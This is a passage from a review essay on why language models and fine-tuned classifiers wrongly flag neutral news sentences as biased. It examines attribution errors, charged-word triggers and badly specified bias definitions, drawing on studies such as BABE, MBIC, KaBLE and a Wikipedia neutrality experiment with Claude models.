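Some of that gap comes from the scoring, so it supports the view less strongly than it seems to. A model had to match the annotators' source, event and label exactly, and FactBank has odd conventions, such as reducing a company's name to "Inc." Murzaku and Rambow had GPT-4o convert the models' answers to the FactBank style. Without that step, R1 would have scored 17.5%. When they gave GPT-4o the correct sources to compare against, R1 still reached only 27.1%, so source names can't be the main problem.

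A bias classifier also only has to recognize that the claim is not the author's, not reconstruct what Trurit believes, so the score of 78.9% is more relevant. But that score pools reported events with ones that the author states directly, so it doesn't show how often models attributed a source's claim to the author. Murzaku and Rambow did sort R1's errors on nested beliefs, and the largest group, 123 of 326, involved the wrong source. They write that R1 most often named the author where it should have named someone in the text, which is the confusion this view predicts. However, their breakdown of the same errors counts 50 cases in which the author was the correct answer, which would be the opposite mistake.

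Newer models score much higher on a simpler test. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, which includes questions such as "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes, whether or not X is true. Their larger 2025 study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the belief was true but only 64.4% when it was false, and R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

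Those results are for first-person beliefs, but newspapers mostly report third-person ones. When the question was about what Mary believes, false beliefs reduced accuracy by only 1.6% in models released since May 2024, compared with 15.5% in older ones, according to the publisher's summary (Nature Asia, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). KaBLE's questions name the believer and are directly about the belief, so they test only the easiest of the four steps. Still, a current model that flags "Cole believes Reed is a thief" can probably identify the belief as Cole's.

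Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found that models often failed on first-person beliefs because they checked whether a claim was true when asked whether the user believed it. They tested ten open models with 18 ways of expressing a belief, and sorted a sample of the models' written reasoning by strategy. On false claims, models were right 25% of the time when they checked the facts and 76% when they didn't.

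Telling the models not to fact-check raised their accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81% for verbs such as "believe" and "think", while telling them to fact-check lowered it to 37%. So the models could mostly do the task, but fact-checking, a more familiar task, interfered. Something similar might happen in bias detection, with a model judging whether Cole's accusation is fair instead of whether the journalist reported it fairly, but Nguyen and Salim did not test bias detection.

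Evidence also suggests that current models respond to attribution without being asked about it. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) had models estimate the probability of a conclusion before and after receiving one new piece of information. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less strongly if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. Jhang presented this information either as something "you learned" or as something that "someone said".

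In 13 of 15 set-ups, including ones with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models changed their estimates 2.0 to 8.9 points less when told "someone said that U" than when told U. For comparison, new information moved their estimates by 16 to 29 points on average. Nobody knows how much smaller the change should be, since an anonymous remark is still some evidence, but these models clearly don't treat the two statements as equivalent.

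### A judge that counted mentions

The best recent example of a model treating reports as assertions comes from research on hallucination, in which models state things that are false. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026), teams of three AI agents planned a trip. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. A judge model then checked eight of the agents' messages from each run for false statements, and was told to count any statement incompatible with the facts.

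When the agents could read each other's messages, the hallucination rate rose from 0.289 to 0.554. The other agents were mostly reporting the booking agent's mistake rather than repeating it. For example, a planner might write that the booking record lists Lisbon but the task says Barcelona, and the judge would count Lisbon as an error.

Rodrigues had three other models go through the same outputs and say, for each fact, whether the writer asserted a wrong value or attributed it to someone else. The total that the original judge was measuring is then a simple sum:

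mentions of wrong values = wrong values asserted + wrong values attributed.

The new judges also found a large rise, of 0.200, when they counted all mentions, but when they counted only assertions the change was −0.021, which is indistinguishable from zero. Of the 50 outputs from agents that had read about the wrong city, the judges' majority verdict was that 49 attributed the wrong city to another source and none asserted it. Humans have not yet checked these labels, and all the outputs come from one experimental system.

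If bias detectors treat mentioning a claim as making it, they will penalize newspapers for quoting people. A newspaper that quoted twice as many angry politicians would get more flags even if its journalists' own prose stayed the same.

Rodrigues's result partly supports the view, because the original judge counted reported claims as though the writer had made them. But the new judges could separate reported claims from the writer's own when the question called for it, so the inflated rate came largely from the original judge's instruction to flag any incompatible statement. "Confuse" may be the wrong word for a model that follows such an instruction.

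### When models write the report themselves

Models also make attribution errors when they write. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States and asked five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to the details of particular court cases. Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

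Few of these errors involved invented names or numbers. More often, the models dropped the source of a claim or added interpretations that the documents did not support. They stated a senator's opinion about TikTok's dangers, given at a hearing, as fact, and asserted worries that a news article had only quoted. Hagar and colleagues call this "attribution drift". They saw it in all three tools but did not count how often it happened, and a single annotator marked all the answers.

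Attribution drift turns a mention of a claim into an assertion of it, and a classifier makes the same change if it treats Cole's accusation as the journalist's. The resemblance is only suggestive, because a model can drop "the senator said" to save space and still correctly identify the speaker, as a hurried human writer can.

*Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) describes the same confusion in a reading task. One text says that Robin, whose friend wanted her to like an outfit, "said she loved it". The models often treated remarks like this as true. This paper, too, describes recurring errors without counting them.

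### Facts without a source

The view explains least about sentences that don't report anyone's words, such as the one about Reed's conviction. The writer is the only source of that claim, so a classifier that performed all four steps perfectly would still have to decide whether the claim is biased.

The same is true of the Charlottesville sentence and the death toll, and probably of many of the crime and disaster reports that Joshi and colleagues found their system had wrongly flagged.

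A broader version of the view, that models may mistake a description of something bad for approval of it, involves a different kind of mistake. A model might treat a report of a march as support for the marchers, or a finding that women do more housework as a claim that they should. Menzner and Leidner's conjecture about language and talk about language seems to lean this way. This would confuse what is the case with what ought to be, rather than one speaker with another, and a model could do it while identifying every source correctly. The broader version also doesn't fit the model's flag on the Charlottesville sentence. The explanation it generated was that the sentence made the white nationalists look bad, so it is very unlikely to have treated the journalist as a supporter.

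## The view that charged words and subjects trigger the label

The sentence about Reed's conviction quotes nobody, but it contains "convicted" and "theft", and words like these may well be more common in biased sentences than in neutral ones. A model trained on such sentences could learn to treat the words themselves as signs of bias. It would then flag an accurate crime report even if it had correctly identified who was speaking.

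### A classifier that only counts words

A simple classifier shows how charged words and subjects could trigger the label. In this invented example, annotators have labelled 1,000 news sentences biased and 1,000 neutral. The classifier gives each word a weight, which is the number of biased sentences containing the word divided by the number of neutral sentences containing it.

| Word | Biased sentences | Neutral sentences | Weight |
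|---|---|---|---|
| robbing | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| bothered | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| convicted | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| finally | 30 | 20 | 3/2 |
| court | 20 | 30 | 2/3 |
| Tuesday | 20 | 40 | 1/2 |

Every other word has a weight of 1. To judge a new sentence, the classifier multiplies the weights of its words, which gives the odds that the sentence is biased. It flags anything with odds above 1. (This is a naive Bayes classifier, one of the oldest methods of sorting text.)

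- *Councillor Reed finally bothered to answer questions on Tuesday.* The journalist is sneering. The odds are 3/2 × 3 × 1/2 = 2.25, or a 69% chance of bias.
- *On Tuesday a court convicted Councillor Reed of robbing pensioners.* This is a plain crime report. The odds are 1/2 × 2/3 × 2 × 6 = 4, or an 80% chance of bias.

The classifier flags both sentences and is more confident about the crime report. Yet relying on "robbing" works well on the training data, where 30 of the 35 sentences containing it are labelled biased. The annotators may have objected to a different word in those sentences, such as "thug", but they labelled whole sentences, so the classifier also links "robbing" with bias.

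Attribution doesn't help much. If "said" has a weight of 1/2, *Cole said Reed was robbing pensioners* gets odds of 3, the same as *Reed, who was robbing pensioners, said nothing*, in which the journalist makes the accusation.

Language models use word order and context, so none of them labels a sentence from its charged words or subject alone. But fine-tuning rewards a model only for giving the right label. If a few words predict the label well, identifying who said them adds little reward.

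In BABE, the bias label often depends on very few words. Its expert annotators also highlighted the words that made each sentence biased. In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 1.72 highlighted tokens (words or pieces of words) per biased sentence, in a set whose sentences averaged 31 tokens. A classifier of lexical bias should react to such words, so this is not a fault in the data. The classifier makes a mistake when it flags a sentence because the same word appears in a quotation or is the ordinary name for what happened.

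### "There are terrorists in my house"

Banik and colleagues describe errors of this kind in a model that they trained on about 15,000 headlines and Facebook posts about the Israel–Palestine conflict. News outlets had published them in five languages between 7 October 2023 and the end of January 2024, and the team worked from English versions. Three researchers put each text into one of seven categories: unbiased, unclear, not applicable, or biased against Israel, against Palestine, against both or against others. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

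κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers' kappa was 0.65 to 0.68 before they settled their differences by discussion.

RoBERTa was the most accurate of the models Banik and colleagues fine-tuned, at 77%. But it labelled "There are terrorists in my house" as biased against Palestine, although the sentence doesn't mention Palestinians and could be a plea for help. The researchers write that the model often linked words such as "terrorist" and "occupation" with bias, whatever the context.

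They attribute the error on the Netanyahu headline to a different cause, the model's failure to separate the speaker from the narrator. But they also found that mentions of Israeli state actions pushed the model towards "biased against Palestine", and mentions of Hamas towards "biased against Israel", so Netanyahu's name alone may have triggered the label. Replacing it with the name of someone outside the conflict would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations, but they report no such test.

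RoBERTa may have learned both errors from its training labels. The annotators' guidelines list calling Palestinians terrorists as a sign of bias against Palestine, and the word "occupation" as a sign of bias against Israel. One of their examples of bias is a headline about President Biden's response to a "Hamas Terrorist Attack". Another consists almost entirely of quoted remarks by the Hamas leader Osama Hamdan about Israeli "aggression" and "occupation". A person who learned the task from these examples could reasonably conclude that such words make a sentence biased, whoever says them. Banik and colleagues also removed all non-ASCII characters before training, which would have deleted any curly quotation marks.

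These examples come without counts, and all of them are from the fine-tuned RoBERTa. The paper's conclusion about charged words covers models in general, but its results for GPT-5 don't support that. GPT-5, working zero-shot on 2,961 texts, agreed with the human label 55% of the time, with a kappa of 0.34, and leaned towards "unbiased" when a text was subtle. If "terrorist" and "occupation" had been triggering its labels, it should have leaned towards "biased" on this material. Another version of RoBERTa, given the label definitions but not trained on the posts, did over-flag, marking about a third of the neutral texts as biased. Its kappa was only 0.13.

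### Accusations in Bangladeshi newspapers

In *Read Between the Lines*, Lia, Dipta and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on whole articles in Bangla. They collected 200 articles about 46 disputed events, from the Rana Plaza factory collapse to the 2024 protests over job quotas. Annotators labelled 95 of them as critical of the government, 33 as favourable and 72 as neutral. Each model had to choose a label and give a short reason.

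The models were much better at recognizing critical articles than neutral ones. The best F1 was 0.83 for critical articles and 0.68 for neutral ones, and two small models never identified a neutral article correctly. Lia and colleagues suggest that words such as "fraud" and "negligence" make critical articles easier to recognize. They also found that models treated praise as a sign of support for the government. Bangla reporters routinely put a courtesy title such as "Respected Minister" before a politician's name, so a factual article can contain a lot of formal praise.

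One neutral article reported accusations by the opposition party, the BNP, that the government was "unlawful, unelected, and occupying the state power". A small Qwen model labelled the article critical of the government. Lia and colleagues blame vivid language and a poor grasp of who is speaking, but the model's explanation supports only the first cause. It attributed the accusations to the BNP and noted that the article included the government's reply, but cited the article's repeated emphasis on the accusations as evidence of bias. A much larger Qwen model labelled another neutral article favourable to the government because it quoted officials at length. If these explanations reflect how the models chose their labels, neither model seems to have misidentified who was speaking.

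### Which words move a classifier?

In *Beyond the Surface*, Wessel and Horych (2024) tried to measure directly which words a classifier relies on by applying a method called LIME to a RoBERTa model trained on BABE. LIME makes many altered copies of a sentence by deleting or swapping words, records how the model's answer changes, and scores each word for its influence. Across 4,237 words, the scores ranged from −0.38 to 0.78. Most were low, and rare and emotional words, including "Bizarrely", "Lefty" and "heartlessness", scored highest.

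This evidence is weaker than it appears. The top-scoring words occurred only once in the dataset, and a score from a single sentence is far more likely to be extreme than an average over fifty. The analysis also covered only sentences that the experts had labelled biased, where a high score for "heartlessness" is probably correct.

Ghosh also examined wrong flags, using a related method called SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a word to different subsets of the sentence's other words. In the bias-detector classifier, "illegal" raised the probability of bias by about 0.35 in correct flags and 0.14 in wrong ones. "Said" and "Tuesday" lowered it by 0.13 and 0.11 in the wrong flags, much as they do in the toy classifier. On average, individual words also had stronger effects in bias-detector's wrong flags than in its correct ones.

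Ghosh concludes that bias-detector treats emotional and judgmental language as sufficient evidence of bias, because the same kinds of words contributed to its correct and incorrect flags. However, an appendix to the paper reports that function words and words for time dominated the incorrect flags, though there were only 37 of these, so the pattern may not be stable. DA-RoBERTa's 12 incorrect flags fit the view less well, because judgmental words contributed less to them than to its correct flags. One word that did push the model towards an incorrect flag was "claims", which journalists use to attribute a statement and sometimes to cast doubt on it.

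An earlier paper, *To Bias or Not to Bias* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2025), reached the opposite conclusion about the two classifiers. It discusses a BABE sentence which says it is "no surprise" that the politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has embraced the term "Democratic socialism". The experts labelled the sentence unbiased, but DA-RoBERTa flagged it. An attention map, which shows how much weight the model gives each word as it processes a sentence, highlighted "Democratic socialism", and Ghosh and colleagues attributed the flag to the political term. They wrote that bias-detector avoids such triggers, but in the later study it wrongly flagged three times as many sentences as DA-RoBERTa.

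Attention maps are also poor evidence of what caused a label. Chen and colleagues compared three attention-based measures with the words that BABE's experts had highlighted. The match ranged from 0.43 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DA-RoBERTa may have been reacting to "no surprise", the journalist's own comment.

### Adding loaded words and quotation marks

A more informative test is to change a sentence and see whether the label changes. Horych and colleagues inserted loaded adjectives and adverbs into neutral sentences, so that one said the EU had "shockingly" secured an "outrageous" 400 million vaccine doses. If such words were enough to trigger the label, nearly all of the altered sentences should have become "biased". A RoBERTa model trained on human labels changed its answer for only 41% of them, and a version trained on labels from language models did so for 66%, so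 loaded words were often not enough for either model. The higher figure for the second model suggests that training on models' labels may strengthen the effect of loaded words.

Both versions also labeled about 95% of short factual sentences neutral. This is weak evidence of how they would label news of crimes and disasters, because the published example is a dictionary-style definition of "stereotype". Neither this paper nor Wessel and Horych describes a test built around unpleasant facts, which would be the most useful test of this view.

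Wessel and Horych tested quotations using 50 biased statements, 50 neutral ones, and the same 100 statements each quoted inside a neutral sentence. Readers can calculate the share that the model flagged from its accuracy.

| Statement | Flagged on its own | Flagged when quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | 82% | 52% |
| Neutral | 8% | 2% |

They conclude that the model fails to recognize the change in context, since it wrongly flagged about half of the neutral sentences that quoted a biased claim. But attribution lowered the share of sentences flagged from 82% to 52% although the offensive words stayed the same, so those words alone did not decide the label. The test can't show whether the model understood that someone else was speaking, because a toy classifier with a low weight for "say" would also flag fewer sentences of both kinds.

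Some of those flags may be correct. The test sentences don't attribute their claims to anyone in particular, as in "It is often said 'deaf people are not good at following instructions.'" A newspaper that printed this would be repeating a prejudice without naming anyone who holds it. Attributing the claims to a named speaker, as in "Cole said," would have made the test fairer.

Names had a smaller effect. A BABE-trained model labeled the words "Donald Trump" alone as biased, with a confidence of 0.53, and "Hillary Clinton" as not biased, with 0.81. But when Wessel and Horych removed names from a set of test sentences, the F1 score averaged over both labels fell only from 0.82 to 0.79.

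### Do larger models read context better?

Most of this evidence comes from versions of RoBERTa, which have at most a few hundred million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Large language models have far more and might use context well enough to avoid the problem. The Bangla results partly support this. The table shows how often models of each size, pooled together, labelled a neutral article as leaning one way or the other, calculated from the recall that Lia and colleagues report.

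| Size of model | Models | Neutral articles labelled as leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 billion parameters | 3 | 88% |
| 2 to 10 billion | 7 | 65% |
| 10 to 40 billion | 6 | 49% |
| Over 40 billion | 7 | 43% |
| Proprietary, size undisclosed | 5 | 33% |

Error rates also varied between models of the same size. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters wrongly labelled 93% of the neutral articles, while a version of the same size that reasons at length before answering wrongly labelled 24%, the lowest rate of all 28 models. But the reasoning version also missed more of the critical articles (54% against 20%), so reasoning seems mainly to have made it more likely to answer "neutral". Newer models have since replaced the five proprietary ones, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

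*Does Welsh Media Need a Review?* (Parry-Jones, 2026), a study of the Welsh news site Nation.Cymru, is a more recent example of a large model correcting for a small one. Parry-Jones used bias-detector to flag short passages that mentioned a political party. In a sentence such as "Plaid criticised the devastating policy", the party, Plaid Cymru, is the source of the harsh word, not its target. Claude Sonnet 4.6 therefore reread each flagged passage to decide whether the bias was directed at the party named. Without this step, Parry-Jones found, the study would have misattributed 33.4% of the flagged mentions.

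In a check of 50 of Claude's answers, Parry-Jones agreed with 92%. The prompt explained the difference between speaker and target and gave examples, so this shows what a large model can do when asked to make that distinction. The result doesn't mean that a third of the original flags were false, because some of those passages may have been biased against someone else.

Other large models have reacted to charged language despite their size. *Decoding News Narratives* (2024) found that GPT-4 repeatedly produced false positives because it tended to mistake emotional language for framing, the selective emphasis that promotes one reading of a story. GPT-4's uneven error rates across identity groups and its trouble with words such as "vaccine" fit the same pattern. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models from four developers on Chinese news and found that the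 wording of a headline changed how severe and how misleading they judged it to be. The effect on severity shrank substantially when the models could also read the article. That experiment didn't test judgments of bias, but Fettach and De Bie's six models flagged the death toll, which suggests that a large model can still treat grim news as slanted.

### Flags that charged words do not explain

The view accounts well for the reports of crimes and disasters that Joshi and colleagues' system wrongly flagged, and for the Charlottesville sentence, which mentions white nationalists and Nazi flags. It does not explain the wax-worm sentence, which Llama 2 faulted for lack of context. Nor does it explain one of the Bangla errors, in which DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that an article reported a lockdown "in a factual manner" but labelled it favourable to the government because it included few critical voices.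 That reason concerns what the journalist left out, which different wording could not have fixed.

The number of flags can also change while the words stay the same. GPT-4, for example, flagged three times as many neutral MBIC sentences when given them one at a time as when given them in batches of ten. Charged words might explain which sentences a model is most likely to flag, but they can't explain this difference in how many it flagged.

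## The view that the task is badly specified

GPT-4 flagged three times as many of the MBIC sentences when the task changed to showing them one at a time, though their wording stayed the same. On this view, many wrong flags come from how researchers set the task and score the answers. The prompt may define bias differently from the people who labelled the sentences, and possibly neither definition covers quotations. A model could then understand a sentence correctly and still give an answer that is scored as wrong.

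Whether the sentence about Reed's conviction counts as biased depends on the definition of media bias. Someone looking for loaded words would not flag it. Someone looking for missing facts could object that it omits the punishment and whether Reed will appeal. Someone looking for needless details that turn readers against a person would flag it in a story about a traffic accident, but not in one about the trial. All three definitions have been published, and Wessel and colleagues tested how much it matters which one a person or a model uses.

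### Twenty-four definitions of bias

They picked four categories of bias and took three concepts for each from earlier research.

| Category | First concept | Second concept | Third concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | loaded words | grammar that hides who acted | demeaning labels |
| Gender | more visibility for one gender | stereotyped traits | irrelevant attention to looks or family |
| Political | praise or blame for one side | attention to one side's scandals only | framing the same facts as success or failure |
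| Context | missing facts | weaker treatment of one side's sources | needless details that stir emotion |

They then wrote a short and a long definition of each concept, 24 in total. 354 people in the United States each read six news articles and rated, from 1 to 6, how strongly they agreed that each article contained each category of bias. Each person saw only one definition per category. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B rated all 300 articles under all 24 definitions. This produced 8,496 ratings from people and 28,800 from models.

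The concept affected ratings most for linguistic bias. People's ratings averaged 3.77 when they looked for loaded words, 3.40 for grammar that hides who acted, and 2.97 for demeaning labels. The next table shows the largest gap between any two concepts, in points on the six-point scale.

| Who rated the articles | Linguistic | Gender | Political | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
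| GPT-4o | 1.47 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

(The averages printed in the paper's text imply slightly smaller gaps for people, such as 0.80 for linguistic bias.)

The models' gap was roughly 1.3 to 4 times as large as people's in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The exception was gender bias for Llama, which gave nearly every article the lowest rating whatever the definition. Measured in standard deviations, the largest gap for linguistic bias was 0.56 for people and between 0.90 and 1.68 for the models. The length of the definition mattered much less. Long definitions changed people's ratings only for linguistic bias, raising them by about a quarter of a point.

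Wessel and colleagues suggest that people bring their everyday sense of bias to the task, so the definition they are given affects them less than it affects models, which follow the wording more literally. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also deliberately chose very different definitions, so two ordinary prompts about news bias might well produce smaller shifts.

A shared definition did not produce a shared verdict, either. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of annotators:

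α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Agreement (alpha) among people who had the same definition was 0.56 for political bias but only 0.18 for context bias, 0.17 for linguistic bias and 0.11 for gender bias. Two people rating the same article under the same definition differed by 1.36 points on average. Differences in definition explained only 4.4% of the variance in people's ratings of linguistic bias, and less in the other categories, so most of their disagreement has some other source.

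The models also gave lower bias ratings than people did, averaging 2.09 to 2.45 against 3.11. This counts against the idea that models over-flag because they apply definitions too literally. The study used whole articles and did not examine reported speech separately. It is good evidence that a model's verdict depends on the definition in its prompt, but only indirect evidence about why a model flags Cole's remark.

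### Who decided that the sentence was neutral?

Many of the error rates for news sentences rest on human labels from MBIC or BABE.

Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021) recruited 784 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to label the sentences in *MBIC*. Ten people judged each sentence without seeing the rest of the article. They first highlighted any words that induced bias and then called the whole sentence biased or impartial. To keep them attentive, the researchers paid a small bonus for each highlighted word that somebody else had also highlighted, and charged a small penalty for each word that nobody else had. This rewards people for guessing what others will pick. In a sentence that quotes an insult, the safest guess is probably the insult, even though the journalist is only quoting it.

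Each sentence received the label that more than half of its annotators chose. Up to four in ten annotators may therefore have called an "unbiased" sentence biased, and a model that also labeled it biased was marked wrong. Agreement was low, at 0.21 on Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators), but higher among annotators who shared a political outlook.

BABE was an attempt to get better labels by using master's students with at least six months' experience of media bias research as annotators. *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* describes training them to tell bias from language that is merely polarizing, which is close to the distinction that models seem to miss. The annotators had to give reasons for their labels and met weekly for the first three weeks to discuss them. Alpha rose from 0.21 for MBIC to 0.39 for BABE, which is a clear improvement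 but still a long way from agreement.

The trained annotators labelled the same 1,700 sentences as the crowdworkers, so their verdicts are directly comparable.

| Label | Crowdworkers | Trained annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | 1,018 (60%) | 746 (44%) |
| Unbiased | 533 (31%) | 800 (47%) |
| No majority | 149 (9%) | 154 (9%) |

Given these totals, a program that copied the crowdworkers' labels exactly would have a false-positive rate of at least 15% when judged against the trained annotators' labels. The trained annotators called 746 sentences biased and reached no majority on another 154, for a total of 900. The crowdworkers called 1,018 sentences biased, so at least 118 of those were among the 800 that the trained annotators called unbiased. GPT-4's false-positive rate on BABE was 9%.

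Neither paper's account of the labelling mentions a rule for quotations, although the full instructions, which both teams published separately, may contain one. Without a rule, each annotator would have had to decide alone whether Cole's insult made the journalist's sentence biased. This may explain some of the disagreement, and comparing agreement on sentences with and without quotations could test that.

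### Rules for quotations

Some projects do have a rule about attribution. Banik and colleagues took their posts from FIGNEWS, a research competition, and wrote guidelines inspired by it. Under these guidelines, attribution supports neutrality. One of their neutral examples reports that both parties are willing to negotiate, "according to international mediators".

The rule is easy to misapply, as another example shows. One sentence reports that South Africa had filed an application at the International Court of Justice over allegations of genocide against Israel. The guidelines call it neutral because it attributes the information to the court. The sentence is neutral, but it attributes nothing to the court, which is only where South Africa filed the application. The journalist reports the filing in their own voice.

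*A Corpus for Sentence-level Subjectivity Detection on English News Articles* (2023) uses a simpler rule. Its seven annotators sorted sentences from British news outlets into subjective and objective. They treated quotations as other people's opinions and labelled them objective. CheckThat!, another research competition, later used the corpus, and *nlu@utn at CheckThat! 2025* (Meyer and Roth, 2025) reproduces the guidelines. Under them, quotation marks alone are enough to make a statement objective, so "Crosbie is an extremely violent man" counts as objective when quoted, even though the sentence doesn't name the speaker.

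This seems to settle the case of Cole's remark, but the guidelines have a gap. A sentence also counts as subjective if it "contains discriminating or downgrading expressions", and "thief" is arguably one. Unlike the other four kinds of subjective sentence, this one doesn't depend on what the author does, so a literal-minded reader could apply it to a quotation.

*DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer rubric for a different task, judging whether a chatbot's replies support a stereotype. Neutral discussion counts as not biased, and the judge must not mark a reply as biased merely because it "mentions, quotes, describes, or explains a stereotype". However, a reply that reports other people's arguments for restricting a group's rights is biased if it makes those arguments seem justified "without sufficient distancing". Even with this detail, the judge model agreed with the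 majority of three human annotators on only 79% of 125 replies (Cohen's kappa 0.31).

These rules can conflict, so a model that flags a sentence can be wrong by one standard and arguably right by another. Suppose a journalist writes, *Cole said the council should refuse housing to refugees because they steal.* Under the CheckThat! rule for third-party opinions, the sentence is objective. Banik and colleagues' guidelines treat the attribution as a reason to call it unbiased, although they also label an attributed attack by the singer Idan Raichel as biased. Under the DyMT-ESB rubric, a judge could reasonably call the sentence biased because "said" doesn't distance the writer from the argument, even though news style generally calls for "said".

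Rules like these can help a model a good deal. Meyer and Roth asked Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite whether sentences from the CheckThat! corpus were subjective. The model's F1 score, averaged over the two labels, was 0.66 with the question alone, 0.75 with the definitions, and 0.78 with the full guidelines, including examples.

### A category for every kind of source

A prompt can also make the error more likely. Menzner and Leidner's list of 27 types of bias includes several that concern sources, and some of the definitions are so broad that ordinary attribution can seem to fit them. The sentences in this table are invented.

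| Sentence | Type it can seem to fit | What the type covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cole, Reed's rival, said Reed had stolen public money. | Source selection | citing sources who are probably biased on the topic |
| Police said Reed had stolen public money. | External validation | treating a claim as true because an authority supports it |
| Residents said Reed had stolen public money. | Ambiguous attribution | crediting a position to a broad, unnamed group |
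| Reed had stolen public money. | Unsubstantiated claims | stating something as fact without adequate evidence |

Whatever the journalist does about the source, some type of bias fits. A careful reader would object that the second sentence only reports that the police made the accusation, without treating it as true. But Fettach and De Bie's six models made much the same mistake when they flagged a journalist's reliance on a public health agency as biased.

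At least for GPT-4, the bias types that concern sources can explain very few wrong flags. Across BABE and BASIL, GPT-4 flagged 1,317 sentences, correctly or not. It put 775 of them under word choice, 8 under source selection and 7 under ambiguous attribution. The published table omits external validation because no model used that type more than 100 times.

They may matter more for other models. GPT-3.5 applied the label "ambiguous attribution" 125 times. The version of GPT-3.5 that Menzner and Leidner fine-tuned on synthetic articles applied "source selection" 165 times, more than any other model, and wrongly flagged more neutral sentences than any other model on both collections. GPT-4 had written those articles to cover all 27 types evenly, which ordinary news does not. Training on them may have led the model to flag rare types too often, though the synthetic articles differed from real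 news in other ways.

The models' choice of type is also unreliable. Menzner and Leidner assigned types by hand to 133 biased sentences, and GPT-4, the best of the models, chose the same type 45% of the time. The models other than GPT-3.5, whose choices were close to random, never correctly identified ambiguous attribution. So when a model gives a type for a wrong flag, the definition of that type may not have caused the error. GPT-3.5 also didn't flag more neutral sentences with the longer list of types than with a coarser one, although deleting the definitions altogether had reduced its wrong flags in the earlier tests.

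### A sentence without its article

MBIC and BABE argue that bias in word choice rarely depends on anything outside the sentence, so both collected single sentences. That is reasonable for loaded words, but not for missing facts. One definition that Wessel and colleagues tested gives the example of an article that reports that a drug was effective in clinical trials but leaves out that the trial had only 30 participants. A model that receives only the sentence about the drug can't check whether the next sentence gives the number. A prompt that lists missing context as a kind of bias therefore encourages the model to flag the sentence for leaving out facts that the article may include.

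Llama 2 flagged the wax-worm sentence for this sort of reason. That counted as an error partly because the prompt covered context, among other things, while MBIC's annotators, whose labels were the answer key, had looked mainly for biased words.

Menzner and Leidner consider all 27 types detectable in a single sentence, but they acknowledge that some would benefit from more context. For example, a report of a protest that ignores a larger counter-protest looks fine to anyone who doesn't know about the counter-protest. The effect on wrong flags is probably modest, though, because removing the context categories from the earlier prompt reduced GPT-3.5's total only slightly.

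Without the surrounding article, it can also be unclear who is speaking. Meyer and Roth's system of three small classifiers often wrongly marked personal stories as subjective. Some of these may have been quotations, but nothing in the sentences themselves showed it.

Supplying the whole article doesn't settle what counts as missing, because a journalist could always have included more. The people in the definition study had the full text and still gave context bias the highest average rating of the four categories (3.61), but they agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance.

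### Claude and Wikipedia's neutrality rule

The clearest evidence that instructions can produce false positives comes from Wikipedia. Ahamed, Wang and Matthews (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Bias Detection on Wikipedia*, took 400 sentences from a collection of Wikipedia edits. Volunteer editors had rewritten 201 of them to make them more neutral, and these count as biased. The other 199 count as neutral. Three Claude models then classified every sentence under four prompts:

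1. The bare prompt only told the model to classify the sentence as biased or neutral.
2. The policy prompt added a short summary of Wikipedia's neutrality policy, and an instruction to classify even slight violations as biased.
3. The explained prompt spelled out each part of the policy.
4. The last prompt added examples of violations and how to fix most of them.

The counts in this table follow from the precision and recall that Ahamed and colleagues report.

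| Model | Prompt | Neutral sentences flagged (of 199) | Biased sentences found (of 201) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | bare | 89 (45%) | 122 | 58.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | policy | 164 (82%) | 189 | 56.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | explained | 151 (76%) | 178 | 56.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | with examples | 114 (57%) | 155 | 60.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | bare | 34 (17%) | 87 | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | policy | 90 (45%) | 151 | 65.0% |
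| Claude Haiku 4.5 | explained | 75 (38%) | 138 | 65.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | with examples | 90 (45%) | 145 | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | bare | 7 (4%) | 15 | 51.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | policy | 47 (24%) | 119 | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | explained | 60 (30%) | 137 | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | with examples | 57 (29%) | 126 | 67.0% |

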